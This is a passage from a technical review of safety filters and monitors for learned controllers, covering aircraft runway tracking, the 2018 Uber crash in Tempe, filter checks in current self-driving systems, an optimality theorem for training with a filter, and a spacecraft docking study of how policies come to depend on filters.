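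With the monitor in place, the argument has three main claims: the monitor detects conditions that neither network can handle, the switch works, and the fallback can keep the aircraft safe wherever it takes over. Engineers can examine each claim without explaining how the networks process an image.

Without the monitor, the argument loses all three claims and must instead show that the network's own errors would stay within what the steering controller can tolerate in every combination of light, fog, dirt and starting position. A proof would be hard even to state, since nobody can specify every image that a runway camera might produce. Testing would be slow, because each simulated run takes about three minutes in real time. Even a modest target of one failure in 100,000 hours would require six million runs without a failure, or about 34 years on one simulator. Those runs would also have to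 include unusual cases. He and Schumann point out that one hand-made training set, recorded on normal trips down the runway, would not cover an aircraft that enters halfway along.

### Why the policy's own error rate still matters

It may seem not to matter how often a valid filter has to intervene, but real filters sometimes fail. A simple estimate of the risk is

accident rate = r × m,

where r is the number of unsafe proposals per flight hour and m is the chance that the monitor misses one. For simplicity, a miss here includes a failed recovery, and every miss causes an accident.

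If the policy makes one unsafe proposal in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one in a million such proposals, the accident rate is one in a billion hours. Splitting the risk this way also makes testing practical. By the rule of three, testers need about 3,000 hours without an unsafe proposal and three million staged unsafe proposals without a miss, instead of three billion hours of flight. If each result has 95 per cent confidence, both hold with at least 90 per cent.

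Suppose engineers train a new policy with the filter on, and it learns to rely on the filter, as the pendulum policies in the Neural Simplex study did. If the new policy proposes an unsafe action once every 10 hours, the accident rate is 100 times higher, even though the filter is unchanged.

| Policy | Unsafe proposals | Accidents with the filter | Accidents without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
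| Rarely needs the filter | 1 in 1,000 hours | 1 in 1 billion hours | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| Leans on the filter | 1 in 10 hours | 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in 10 hours |

To bring the second policy back to one accident in a billion hours, the filter could miss only one proposal in 100 million. The last column assumes that the policy makes unsafe proposals as often with the filter off as with it on. It could make them more often, because without corrections it may reach situations that it never met in training.

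Ordinary flight tests with the filter on would probably show no accidents with either policy, so the difference would appear only in the record of interventions. An approval that lets engineers upgrade the network freely could therefore allow the risk to rise a hundredfold without a change to any certified part. In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks applicants to record operating data and to set target values and thresholds for checking their design assumptions in service. A maximum intervention rate would be a natural threshold for detecting such a rise in risk.

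The multiplication is reliable only if m is the chance of a miss *given that the policy has just proposed something unsafe*. A shared sensor can make that chance much higher than the monitor's overall miss rate. Suppose that once in a million hours a sensor fault makes the policy propose something unsafe and also prevents the monitor from detecting it. That fault alone would cause accidents at 1,000 times the target rate. The choice of policy would then matter less, because the total rate would be about 1.001 accidents per million hours with the first policy and 1.1 with the second, a difference of only 10 per cent. In that case engineers should fix the shared sensor before they retrain the policy.

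The monitor can also miss several unsafe proposals in a row. If it is not working for an entire ten-hour flight, the first policy has about a 1 per cent chance of making an unsafe proposal during that flight, and the second has about a 63 per cent chance. This makes the second policy about 63 times as dangerous as the first, rather than 100 times.

The independent backup that EASA may require addresses failures with a shared cause, as does the input manager in F3269, which compares separately measured quantities. On the centreline tracker, dirt on the lens could mislead both the network and any monitor that judges image quality from the same camera. The monitor could check the camera against a position estimate from satellite navigation.

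### The costs of a certified monitor

One objection to a filter is that it only moves the certification problem, because the monitor and fallback need certifying too. The 51 pieces of evidence in the military study show that this is a lot of work. Engineers know how to do this kind of work, though, and much of it carries over when they retrain the network, although changing the filter itself can reopen the approval. The objection is strongest where no simple fallback exists. A taxiing aircraft can brake and stop, but an aircraft landing by camera in fog needs a fallback that can land or climb away safely, and certifying that fallback may be almost as hard as certifying the original controller.

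False alarms are hard to avoid because a monitor makes so many checks. At ten checks a second, it makes 36 million in 1,000 hours. Even if only one check in a million gives a false alarm, a policy that makes one unsafe proposal in that time will trigger 36 false alarms for one real danger. Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring a warning sign to persist before the monitor acts. One of the tracker's switching rules requires the image to stay blurred for ten seconds and the second network to have been inactive for the previous twenty. This delays the response, and at 5 m/s an aircraft rolls 50 metres in ten seconds. That delay may be acceptable for choosing between two adequate networks, but not for stopping an aircraft that is already drifting towards the grass.

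A filter can also reduce the performance that made the network attractive. F3269 limits the loss by allowing the monitor to return control to the network once its behaviour is acceptable again. Some loss will remain because the aircraft has to avoid any conditions in which engineers can't show that both the monitor and the fallback work, even if the network could handle them.

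## Road vehicles: the emergency brake switched off in Tempe, and the checks kept today

False alarms and interference can both lead engineers to switch off a safety check. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had weakened one safety check on its test cars because of false alarms and disabled another because of interference. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash largely from the car's own records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

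Uber had added its own driving system to the car, a 2017 Volvo XC90. The system used radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Volvo's built-in City Safety system warned the driver of a collision ahead and braked if the driver did nothing. It acted as a safety filter on a human driver, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system took over. An Uber employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and intervene.

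### The last six seconds

Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
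| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; the software plans to steer round it |
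| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | None recorded | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had already slowed slightly, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

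Two design choices kept the software from predicting that Herzberg would cross. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not track her steady movement across the road. It also could not assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers.

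### Why neither brake acted

Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for not running City Safety alongside Uber's system. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. And if both systems sent brake commands at once, the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between them. These were integration problems and didn't imply that City Safety was a poor check.

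Uber's own software could also brake, but Uber had restricted it. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported the NTSB's preliminary finding that emergency braking was off under computer control to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and could change its braking by no more than 5 m/s² per second, a rate known as jerk. Uber defined an emergency as any situation in which preventing a collision would require exceeding either limit.

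In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it rechecked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator could take over during that second, but the software did not alert her when it began. If the danger remained afterward, the software braked to its limits only when that would prevent the collision. When it would not, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

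These rules almost ruled out emergency braking. A situation counted as an emergency only if the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, and a second later the car was even closer. The car could therefore brake hard only if the situation had eased during that second. If the danger was real and persisted, the operator was the only protection left.

The car would probably have hit Herzberg even without the one-second delay. When the software recognised the emergency, the car's recorded speed was 19.3 m/s and it was about 22 m from the point of impact. Braking at a steady 7 m/s², it would have needed 19.3²/(2 × 7), or about 27 m, to stop.

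Removing the delay alone would have achieved little, because the jerk limit would still have made the collision nearly as fast as the real one. With the limit at 5 m/s² per second, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds left. It would have reached Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted later, it would have reached her at about 23 mph. The more serious failure was that the software took more than four seconds to work out that she was in the car's way.

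### What the Volvo's brake might have done

Volvo later simulated City Safety in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The simulated system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before. It avoided the collision in 17 variations, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph.

These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The limits the NTSB gives for City Safety also don't quite match the simulation. The system could respond to pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, but the car was traveling at nearly 44 mph when the brakes would have come on. The system could slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, which would leave it at about 16 mph, not below 10 mph as in the simulation. The NTSB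 does not explain the difference.

Track tests partly support the simulation. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash with the same model of car at the same speed and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology could avoid an adult pedestrian at up to 37 mph. These results make it likely that City Safety would at least have made the impact much slower, but less certain that it would have prevented the collision.

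City Safety detected and classified pedestrians independently of Uber's software, so it might have worked where that software failed. A check that took its list of objects from Uber's software would have started from the same mistaken prediction.

### The operator's part, and what Uber changed

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. She was streaming a television show and looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

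Uber had made such a lapse more likely and more dangerous. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing the operators. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor automation badly, and worse when it seldom fails. The agency listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing to the crash, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

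Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed on 20 December 2018 with City Safety left on. By then, its engineers had moved Uber's radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo to decide when each system's braking command should take priority. Removing both obstacles to running the systems together therefore took at most nine months.

Uber also changed its own software. It removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe, and kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. The software could now predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car identified Herzberg as a pedestrian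 88 m away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, early enough to prevent the crash.

Uber reported no rise in false alarms after removing the delay. This is weak evidence about city driving in general, because by then Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at 25 mph or less, while the car in Tempe had been traveling at nearly 45 mph.

The crash is good evidence that disabling an independent check to avoid interference can be dangerous. Uber switched off City Safety without replacing all of its functions, and the NTSB concluded that this increased the risk of testing on public roads. The crash is not evidence about whether driving software comes to rely on a safety system it was trained with, because Uber had not trained its software with City Safety active. Leaving City Safety on would not have been enough by itself, since radar interference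 could have made it brake unnecessarily or miss a real danger.

### Learned driving systems in 2025 and 2026

Neural networks now do much more of the driving. In an *end-to-end* system, a network turns raw sensor data directly into steering and speed commands. Companies disagree about whether these commands should pass a separate check before the car carries them out.

Waymo, whose robotaxis have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, keeps a safety filter in its cars. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that generates possible paths for the car and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), also from Waymo, adds that the layer checks every path against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

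Waymo's main argument is that it is hard to see how a pure end-to-end system reaches a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said the company had tried such systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), which reports the interview, points out that Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion. If regulators adopted Waymo's standards, newer rivals would have more to prove.

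Waymo describes its check as AI-based and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it may be harder to verify than a formula for stopping distance. The check may also share some errors with the system it checks, because in the 2025 description the model that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them. If the check relies on those signals to detect what is on the road, it could miss the same objects as the model. Waymo does not say how separate the check's perception is from the model's.

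NVIDIA takes a different approach in its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end system does the core driving, while a "classical" system, built by more traditional methods, runs in parallel to provide guardrails. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the second system adds redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. A separate system could help in a case like Tempe, where the car's driving system detected an object but misclassified it.

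According to TechInformed (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained in January 2026 that an evaluator returns the car to the "simpler, safer guardrail system" when confidence is low. This resembles Simplex, but a Simplex module switches when the fallback might no longer be able to recover, whatever the policy's confidence. Neural networks can be confident and wrong, so a switch based on confidence alone would miss some dangers.

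During a test drive, Huang said he favored keeping the classical system because, with NVIDIA's learned driving model, Alpamayo, "we don't know what it can't do" (Hawkins, *Nvidia's head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan*). Engineers can verify the classical system more easily because it follows established processes. Mercedes-Benz's chief executive, Ola Källenius, also argued for caution, saying that "sorry is not going to cut it" when a 4,000-pound object is moving at 50 miles an hour (Constellation Research, *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

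The CLA still needs a supervising driver, as Uber's test car did. Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA also plan to use the paired systems in an S-Class designed for robotaxi service (Soares, *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*). Without a supervising driver, the classical system would have to handle failures that a person might have caught.

Tesla relies most heavily on the learned system. Hawkins reports that it uses only end-to-end networks, and Axios describes its system as end-to-end and camera-only. These descriptions cover the driving software, but not whether a conventional emergency brake can still override it.

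Xinzhou Wu, NVIDIA's head of automotive, told Hawkins that end-to-end models handle speed bumps and lane changes less mechanically, which makes customers more willing to use them. The British company Wayve sells driving software to many carmakers. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, argues in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that one general model spreads development costs and adapts quickly to each customer, whereas a separate network for every application would overload the company.

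Neither argument rules out a separate check. Waymo also found that a few large models work better than many specialised ones, but it still put a validation layer after them. The better argument against a check is that, as Uber feared, false alarms can make an otherwise smooth driving system brake unnecessarily.

The companies' safety records do not show how much the checks improve safety. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have, but that figure measures the whole system, including its sensors, maps and choice of roads. An NVIDIA executive told Hawkins that drivers had to take over about as often from NVIDIA's system as from Tesla's, but takeovers mostly reflect everyday driving, and a check is useful in rare emergencies. To measure a check's value, a company would have to run the same driving model through the same simulated dangerous situations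 with the check on and then off.

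## Training and deploying with the same filter: an optimality theorem

Oh and colleagues prove that a safety filter need not reduce performance in the long run, although engineers who weaken or remove one often do so because it seems to. If a policy trains with a filter that intervenes only when necessary, and then runs with the same filter, the two together can do the task as well as any controller that never fails. The guarantee covers the policy and the filter as a pair, and the same mathematics shows why the policy may be unsafe alone.

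### The decision process and the perfect filter

Reinforcement learning theory usually models a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Oh and colleagues add a set of failure states that the policy must have zero probability of ever entering. The goal in this *safety-critical* decision process is to find the policy with the highest expected return (total discounted reward) among those that meet this requirement.

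Much research on safe reinforcement learning uses a weaker requirement that only limits the expected penalty for violations. If a crash has a penalty of 1 and the limit is 0.01 per run, a policy that crashes once in 100 runs meets the requirement.

The *largest safe set*, Ω\*, contains every safe state, including any that engineers have not proved safe. An action is safe if every state it might lead to is also in Ω\*. Outside Ω\*, every policy has some chance of eventually failing, so a filter that allows any other action loses its safety guarantee.

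A filter φ takes the state s and the proposed action a, and returns the action φ(s, a) that the machine carries out. It is *perfect* if two things hold everywhere in Ω\*:

- φ(s, a) is safe, whatever a is.
- If a is already safe, φ(s, a) = a.

A perfect filter is therefore valid and as permissive as possible. The car's switching filter comes close to this standard.

In the filtered environment, proposing a has the effects and the reward of φ(s, a).

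### The three parts and their proof

The theorem assumes that every training run starts inside Ω\*, that rewards are bounded, and that the machine's behaviour, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. It has three parts.

1. *Safe learning.* Whatever policies the algorithm tries during training, the machine stays in Ω\*.
2. *Convergence.* An algorithm that is certain to converge on ordinary decision processes with fixed rules and bounded rewards also converges in the filtered environment.
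3. *Optimality.* If a policy's return in the filtered environment is within ε of the best possible there, the policy and filter together are within ε of the best safe policy in the original process.

Safe learning follows from the same induction as the Simplex proof, with Ω\* in place of the recoverable region.

An existing convergence proof for a learning algorithm still applies when the filter is used in training, as long as the proof's other conditions, such as enough exploration, hold. The filter is a fixed function of the state and the proposed action, so the filtered environment is itself an ordinary decision process. The algorithm receives only states and rewards, and its calculations don't depend on whether the filter affected them.

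The proof of optimality compares the best value V(s) that a policy can achieve from each state. In the original process,

V(s) = max over safe actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and E is the average over what might happen. In the filtered environment,

V(s) = max over all actions a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′) ],

where s′ now follows from φ(s, a). The filter never outputs an unsafe action, and it can output every safe one because it leaves safe proposals alone. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same set of actions. Because γ is below 1, such an equation has only one bounded solution, so the best achievable values are equal. A policy in the filtered environment also carries out exactly the same actions as the policy and filter together in the original process. Any shortfall ε is therefore the same in both.

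A valid filter is enough for safe learning, but optimality also requires the filter to be permissive. If the filter enforces a smaller safe set, the same argument shows that the policy and filter together can match the best policy that stays inside that set. For example, a filter that limits a car to walking pace would keep training safe, but training would produce only the best driving possible at that speed.

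*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already proved a related result for a filter that replaces each unsafe action with a random safe one. Oh and colleagues add the use of the largest safe set. Without it, an overcautious definition of "safe" could hide a loss of performance.

### Tests with imperfect filters

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks. In the Goal task, a small car drives to a fixed point among four pillars. In the Circle task, it follows a circle as fast as possible. A square wall surrounds each course, and crossing the wall or hitting a pillar is a violation. They trained each method five times with different random seeds.

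Neither of their filters was perfect. The standard exact method cannot handle more than about six continuous state variables, and the car's observations had 40 or 72. The researchers therefore trained a fallback controller and a neural network that estimates whether a state is safe. Their *value-based filter* used the network's estimate. Their *rollout-based filter* simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback controller, and allowed the action only if the car safely slowed almost to a stop. A stopped car is safe in both tasks, so this filter is valid even if its fallback controller is poor, much as in Black-Box Simplex.

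Training with the rollout-based filter produced no violations in either task. Training with the value-based filter produced some, but fewer than either baseline. One baseline used the same learning algorithm without a filter and ended each run at the first violation. The other was a method that trains within a budget for violations.

On Goal, the filtered policies earned about as much as the unfiltered one, and the budget method needed much longer training to match them. On Circle, the policy with the rollout-based filter earned significantly more than all the others. It also learned faster, probably because driving for speed pushes the car towards the wall and the filter prevents much of that wasted exploration. This would matter less on Goal, where the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway.

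Matching a baseline is weaker evidence than matching the best safe return, which nobody knows for these tasks. *FAITH* includes a simpler test in which the researchers could calculate that return. A point moves along a line and must stay within one unit of the centre, but the reward draws it towards targets two units away. Returns are negative, so closer to zero is better.

| Controller | Average return | Runs without a violation |
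|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller, calculated | −219.37 | 100% |
| Policy trained with an exact filter | −219.40 | 100% |
| Policy trained with a learned filter | −220.64 | 100% |
| Policy trained with a filter based on a simplified model | −241.39 | 99.95% |

The policy with the exact filter came within 0.03 of the best safe return, as the theorem predicts. The filter based on a simplified model lowered the return by about 10 per cent. Loosening that filter raised the return to −187.46, but every run broke the safety rule.

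*FAITH* also tested policies that were trained without the learned filter and then run with it. On a car-circling task like the one above, their average return was 9.0, compared with 19.2 for policies trained with the filter on. The difference supports training with the filter if it will be on during deployment.

### Why the guarantee belongs to the pair

Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from proposing a in state s and then following the policy. In the filtered environment,

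Q(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′).

Here V is the value of following the current policy. Suppose u is unsafe and the filter replaces it with c. Since c is safe, the filter leaves c unchanged when the policy proposes it directly, so φ(s, u) = φ(s, c) = c. Substituting both into the equation gives Q(s, u) = Q(s, c), and further training in the same environment will not break this tie.

Consider a robot at a junction where a detour earns 1. The filter corrects "forward" to the detour, because going forward would take the robot over a ledge at a cost of 100. If the policy proposes "forward" with probability p, it earns 1 with the filter on, whatever p is. With the filter off, it earns

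(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−100) = 1 − 101p.

| Chance of proposing "forward" | Average return with the filter | Average return without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 | −0.01 |
| 50% | 1 | −49.5 |
| 100% | 1 | −100 |

All four policies are optimal in the filtered environment, and the theorem applies to each. Training could produce any of them, depending on the network's starting weights, chance during exploration, and what the network has learned in similar places where "forward" was a good choice. A policy can therefore come to depend on the filter even when the filter is perfect and training succeeds completely.

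An unsafe proposal is tied in value only with the action that replaces it. If the filter brakes hard when steering would have been better, the unsafe proposal earns less than steering, and ordinary training discourages it. The random replacement in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* has the same effect, because an unsafe proposal is worth only the average of the safe actions. With minimal correction, however, the nearest permitted action is often also the best safe action when the task draws a policy towards the edge of the safe set. A filter that reduces performance only slightly may therefore give the policy little incentive to avoid danger.

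*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) is an early paper that describes this problem. Its filters, called shields, are derived by engineers from a simplified model with a finite number of states. If the shield replaces an unsafe action and the algorithm assigns the replacement's reward to the unsafe action, the policy never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield must stay on after training. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports this outcome in a version of the video game Snake. Policies that trained with a shield, but got no feedback about blocked actions, failed to learn the safety rules. With the shield off, they did worse than policies that had trained without one. The next section covers a larger study of spacecraft docking, which measured the effect in 880 trained agents.

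The learning algorithm also matters. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that some common algorithms ignore changes to their actions, while others learn to avoid changes that reduce reward. But even those others have no incentive to avoid a correction that earns as much as the best safe action, because it does not reduce reward.

### Correction in the environment or in the policy

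Engineers can treat the filter as the last layer of the policy instead of as part of the environment, so that the learning algorithm can calculate how the filter changes each proposal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares the two arrangements for filters that make minimal corrections and proves that the best achievable return is the same in both. In both, many different proposals still result in the same action, a tie that the paper calls *action aliasing*.

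The difficulty appears in the earlier example of the car with the control barrier function, where the filter turned a request to accelerate at 2 m/s² into braking at 0.5 m/s². It would do the same to a request to hold a steady speed. Many algorithms improve a policy by calculating how a small change in the action would affect the expected return. If the filter is in the environment, an accurate estimate of the return is the same for all these requests. If the filter is in the policy, a small change in the request does not change the filter's output. Either way, the calculation gives zero and provides no direction for improving the policy.

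With the filter in the policy, the slope in the flat region is always zero, whereas with the filter in the environment, the region is flat only when the estimate of the return is accurate, so early errors may leave a useful slope. Markgraf and colleagues' results on four simulated tasks fit this difference. For an algorithm whose policy always picks the same action in the same state, putting the filter in the environment often gave better returns, and several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge. Training with the filter in the policy also took roughly 4 to 12 times as long. Adding training terms to counter aliasing removed most of its disadvantage in returns, and sometimes reversed it. For another algorithm, which estimates the value of states but not of individual actions, the two arrangements produced identical policies.

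When the filter is the policy's final layer, the safe policy consists of the network and the filter together. An engineer who removes the filter is left with the network's uncorrected proposals, which are not guaranteed to be safe.

### How a penalty breaks the tie

Designers can break the tie by subtracting reward whenever the filter intervenes. At the junction, a penalty of k per intervention changes the return with the filter on to 1 − kp. For any k above zero, the best policy never proposes "forward". *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* used a penalty of 100 for each blocked action, and the policy learned faster as a result.

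Markgraf and colleagues made the penalty proportional to the square of the correction:

penalty = w × ‖a − φ(s, a)‖².

When w = 1, the car's request to accelerate at 2 m/s² needs a correction of 2.5 and receives a penalty of 6.25. A request to hold a steady speed needs a correction of 0.5 and receives a penalty of 0.25. The algorithm can now learn that the second request is better, and that braking would be better still.

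In theory, penalizing a policy for triggering the filter does not reduce performance if the filter is perfect. The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, so it never incurs the penalty and its return is unchanged, and the penalty cannot raise any other policy's return. A policy that is optimal with the penalty therefore never triggers the filter from its usual starting points. It would behave the same with the filter off, as long as the machine and its surroundings did not change.

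Real training stops short of the optimum, so a penalty can hurt performance. For the four tasks of Markgraf and colleagues, with the filter in the environment, the table compares training without a penalty to training with w = 2, the largest of the four penalty weights they tried. The figures are averages per test run, and higher returns are better.

| Task | Interventions: no penalty | Interventions: w = 2 | Return: no penalty | Return: w = 2 |
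|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 0.01 | 0 | −11.5 | −45.5 |
| Balancing a quadrotor | 194 | 46 | −49.4 | −42.8 |
| Steering round obstacles | 84 | 97 | −34.2 | −48.1 |
| Running a building's battery and heat pump | 17 | 0 | −16.1 | −20.9 |

The penalty worked on the quadrotor, where safety and good performance both require staying near the balance point. On the pendulum, the filter hardly ever intervened, so a penalty had almost nothing to fix. The exception was the algorithm that estimates only the value of states, whose pendulum policies needed 170 interventions per run without a penalty. A penalty weight of 0.5 reduced this to about 0.5 interventions per run and raised the return from −177 to −25.

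In the obstacle task, the shortest route runs close to the obstacles, and the heavy penalty lowered the return and increased interventions. The squared formula may be partly responsible. A hundred corrections of size 0.1 incur the same penalty as one correction of size 1, so the formula discourages large corrections more than frequent small ones. A weight of 0.5 did slightly better than no penalty. Designers therefore have to tune the weight for each task, as they do when they penalise violations without a filter. A bad weight is less serious here because it reduces performance, while a valid filter still prevents accidents during training.

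A penalty also affects the policy only where the policy has experience. Suppose a second junction, just like the first, appears in one training run in 10,000. With k equal to 1, always proposing "forward" there lowers the average return by 0.0001, which is hard to distinguish from the random variation between runs. With the filter off, the robot would go over the ledge every time it reached that junction. The network may apply what it learned at the first junction to the second, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

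The filter limits what the policy experiences during training. A cautious filter keeps a car well away from the stopping limit, so the policy never practices braking near it. If a gust of wind or a late sensor reading puts the car there after engineers have removed the filter, the policy has to act in a situation that was absent from its training, however well it learned to avoid interventions elsewhere.

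### How far the theorem reaches

Perfect filters are available only for small, well-understood systems. *FAITH* applies the theorem to a learned filter on a humanoid robot but warns that the result is "not a guarantee for the deployed controller", because the learned filter only approximates a perfect one. *Turning Safety into Competence* extends the theorem to competitive games but leaves open how much an imperfect filter weakens the guarantee.

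The filter must also stay fixed. The Simplex designs that enlarge their recoverable region during operation break this assumption, at least until the region stops growing. If a filter keeps its fallback active until a release condition holds, its output depends on whether the fallback is already in control, so designers would have to include the fallback's status in the state for the theorem to apply.

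The theorem's convergence result depends on the algorithm already having a convergence guarantee. Such guarantees exist for simple methods that store a value for every state and action, but generally not for large neural networks. The theorem also doesn't limit how long training takes. The filter made learning faster in the Circle task, but in tests by Markgraf and colleagues, aliasing stopped some runs from converging, even though the best achievable return was the same. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning under a filter to future work.

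## Spacecraft docking: 880 agents tested with the filter on and off

A policy can come to depend on its filter because an unsafe proposal may earn as much reward as the action that replaces it. The theory does not predict how often this happens. Hamilton and colleagues measured it by training 880 policies, which they call agents, and testing each one with the filter on and off. An agent that does much worse with the filter off depends on the filter.

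Hamilton and colleagues also wanted a fairer comparison than earlier work had made. When they tried to replicate other studies of safe training, they found inconsistencies that favoured the safe methods. Some studies had given only the safe agents easier starting positions or better-tuned settings. Others had made the ordinary agents learn to recover from crashes that should have ended the run. When the team corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

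### The tasks and the speed limit

The simplest task was to keep a pendulum within one radian (57 degrees) of upright for 200 steps. In the two docking tasks, one in two dimensions and the other in three, a 12 kg spacecraft started at rest 100 to 150 m from its target and had to come within 20 m of it at less than 0.2 m/s. A faster arrival counted as a crash.

The docking filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer:

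v ≤ 0.2 + 0.00205d,

where v is the speed in metres per second and d is the distance in metres. The limit is 0.51 m/s at 150 m, 0.41 m/s at 100 m and 0.24 m/s at 20 m. The last figure is above the docking speed, so a spacecraft can obey the limit and still crash. A trip from 100 m takes at least 250 seconds at the limit.

The reward favoured fast docking. A docking earned one point, but the main learning algorithm discounted rewards by about 1.1 per cent for each one-second step. At the start of a run, a docking 300 seconds away was therefore worth 0.03 points, and one 150 seconds away was worth 0.18.

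### Five ways to train

Suppose the policy requests thrust towards the target and the filter brakes instead. Three of the five training configurations used a filter, and they differed in what the learning algorithm recorded at such a step:

- **Unpunished:** the algorithm records the thrust, with the reward that followed from braking.
- **Punished:** it records the same thing but subtracts a penalty, which was 0.001 in the docking tasks and 1 for the pendulum.
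- **Corrected action:** it records the braking, as if the policy had chosen it.

The other two configurations had no filter during training. One did not penalize violations of the speed limit, and the other subtracted at least 0.1 from the reward for every step above it.

The study covered explicit and implicit versions of both Simplex and minimal-correction filters. The explicit versions use a safe set defined in advance, and the implicit versions simulate the fallback instead.

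The experiments also used two learning algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) learns only from actions its current policy has just taken. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) reuses older data and puts more emphasis on trying varied actions.

The researchers trained ten agents for each combination, each with a different random seed, the number that sets the chance events in training. They tested only one filter type and four configurations on the pendulum, which brings the total to 88 combinations. After training, each agent did 100 test runs with the filter on and 100 with it off, so every average below covers 1,000 runs.

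### Results with the implicit Simplex filter

On the pendulum, both the punished and the unpunished PPO agents had a success rate of 1.00 with the filter on or off. The filter never intervened in their test runs, so they did not depend on it. The task reward already favoured staying upright, so safety and performance required the same behaviour.

In docking, the reward for arriving early conflicted with the speed limit. The table shows the share of runs in which PPO agents docked, and the average number of steps per run they spent above the limit with the filter off.

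| Task | Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps over limit, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D | Filter, unpunished | 0.92 | 0.34 | 148 |
| 2D | Filter, punished | 0.73 | 0.46 | 148 |
| 2D | No filter, no penalty | 0.73 | 0.27 | 144 |
| 2D | No filter, penalty for violations | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 3D | Filter, unpunished | 0.50 | 0.44 | 152 |
| 3D | Filter, punished | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1 |
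| 3D | No filter, no penalty | 0.35 | 0.27 | 149 |
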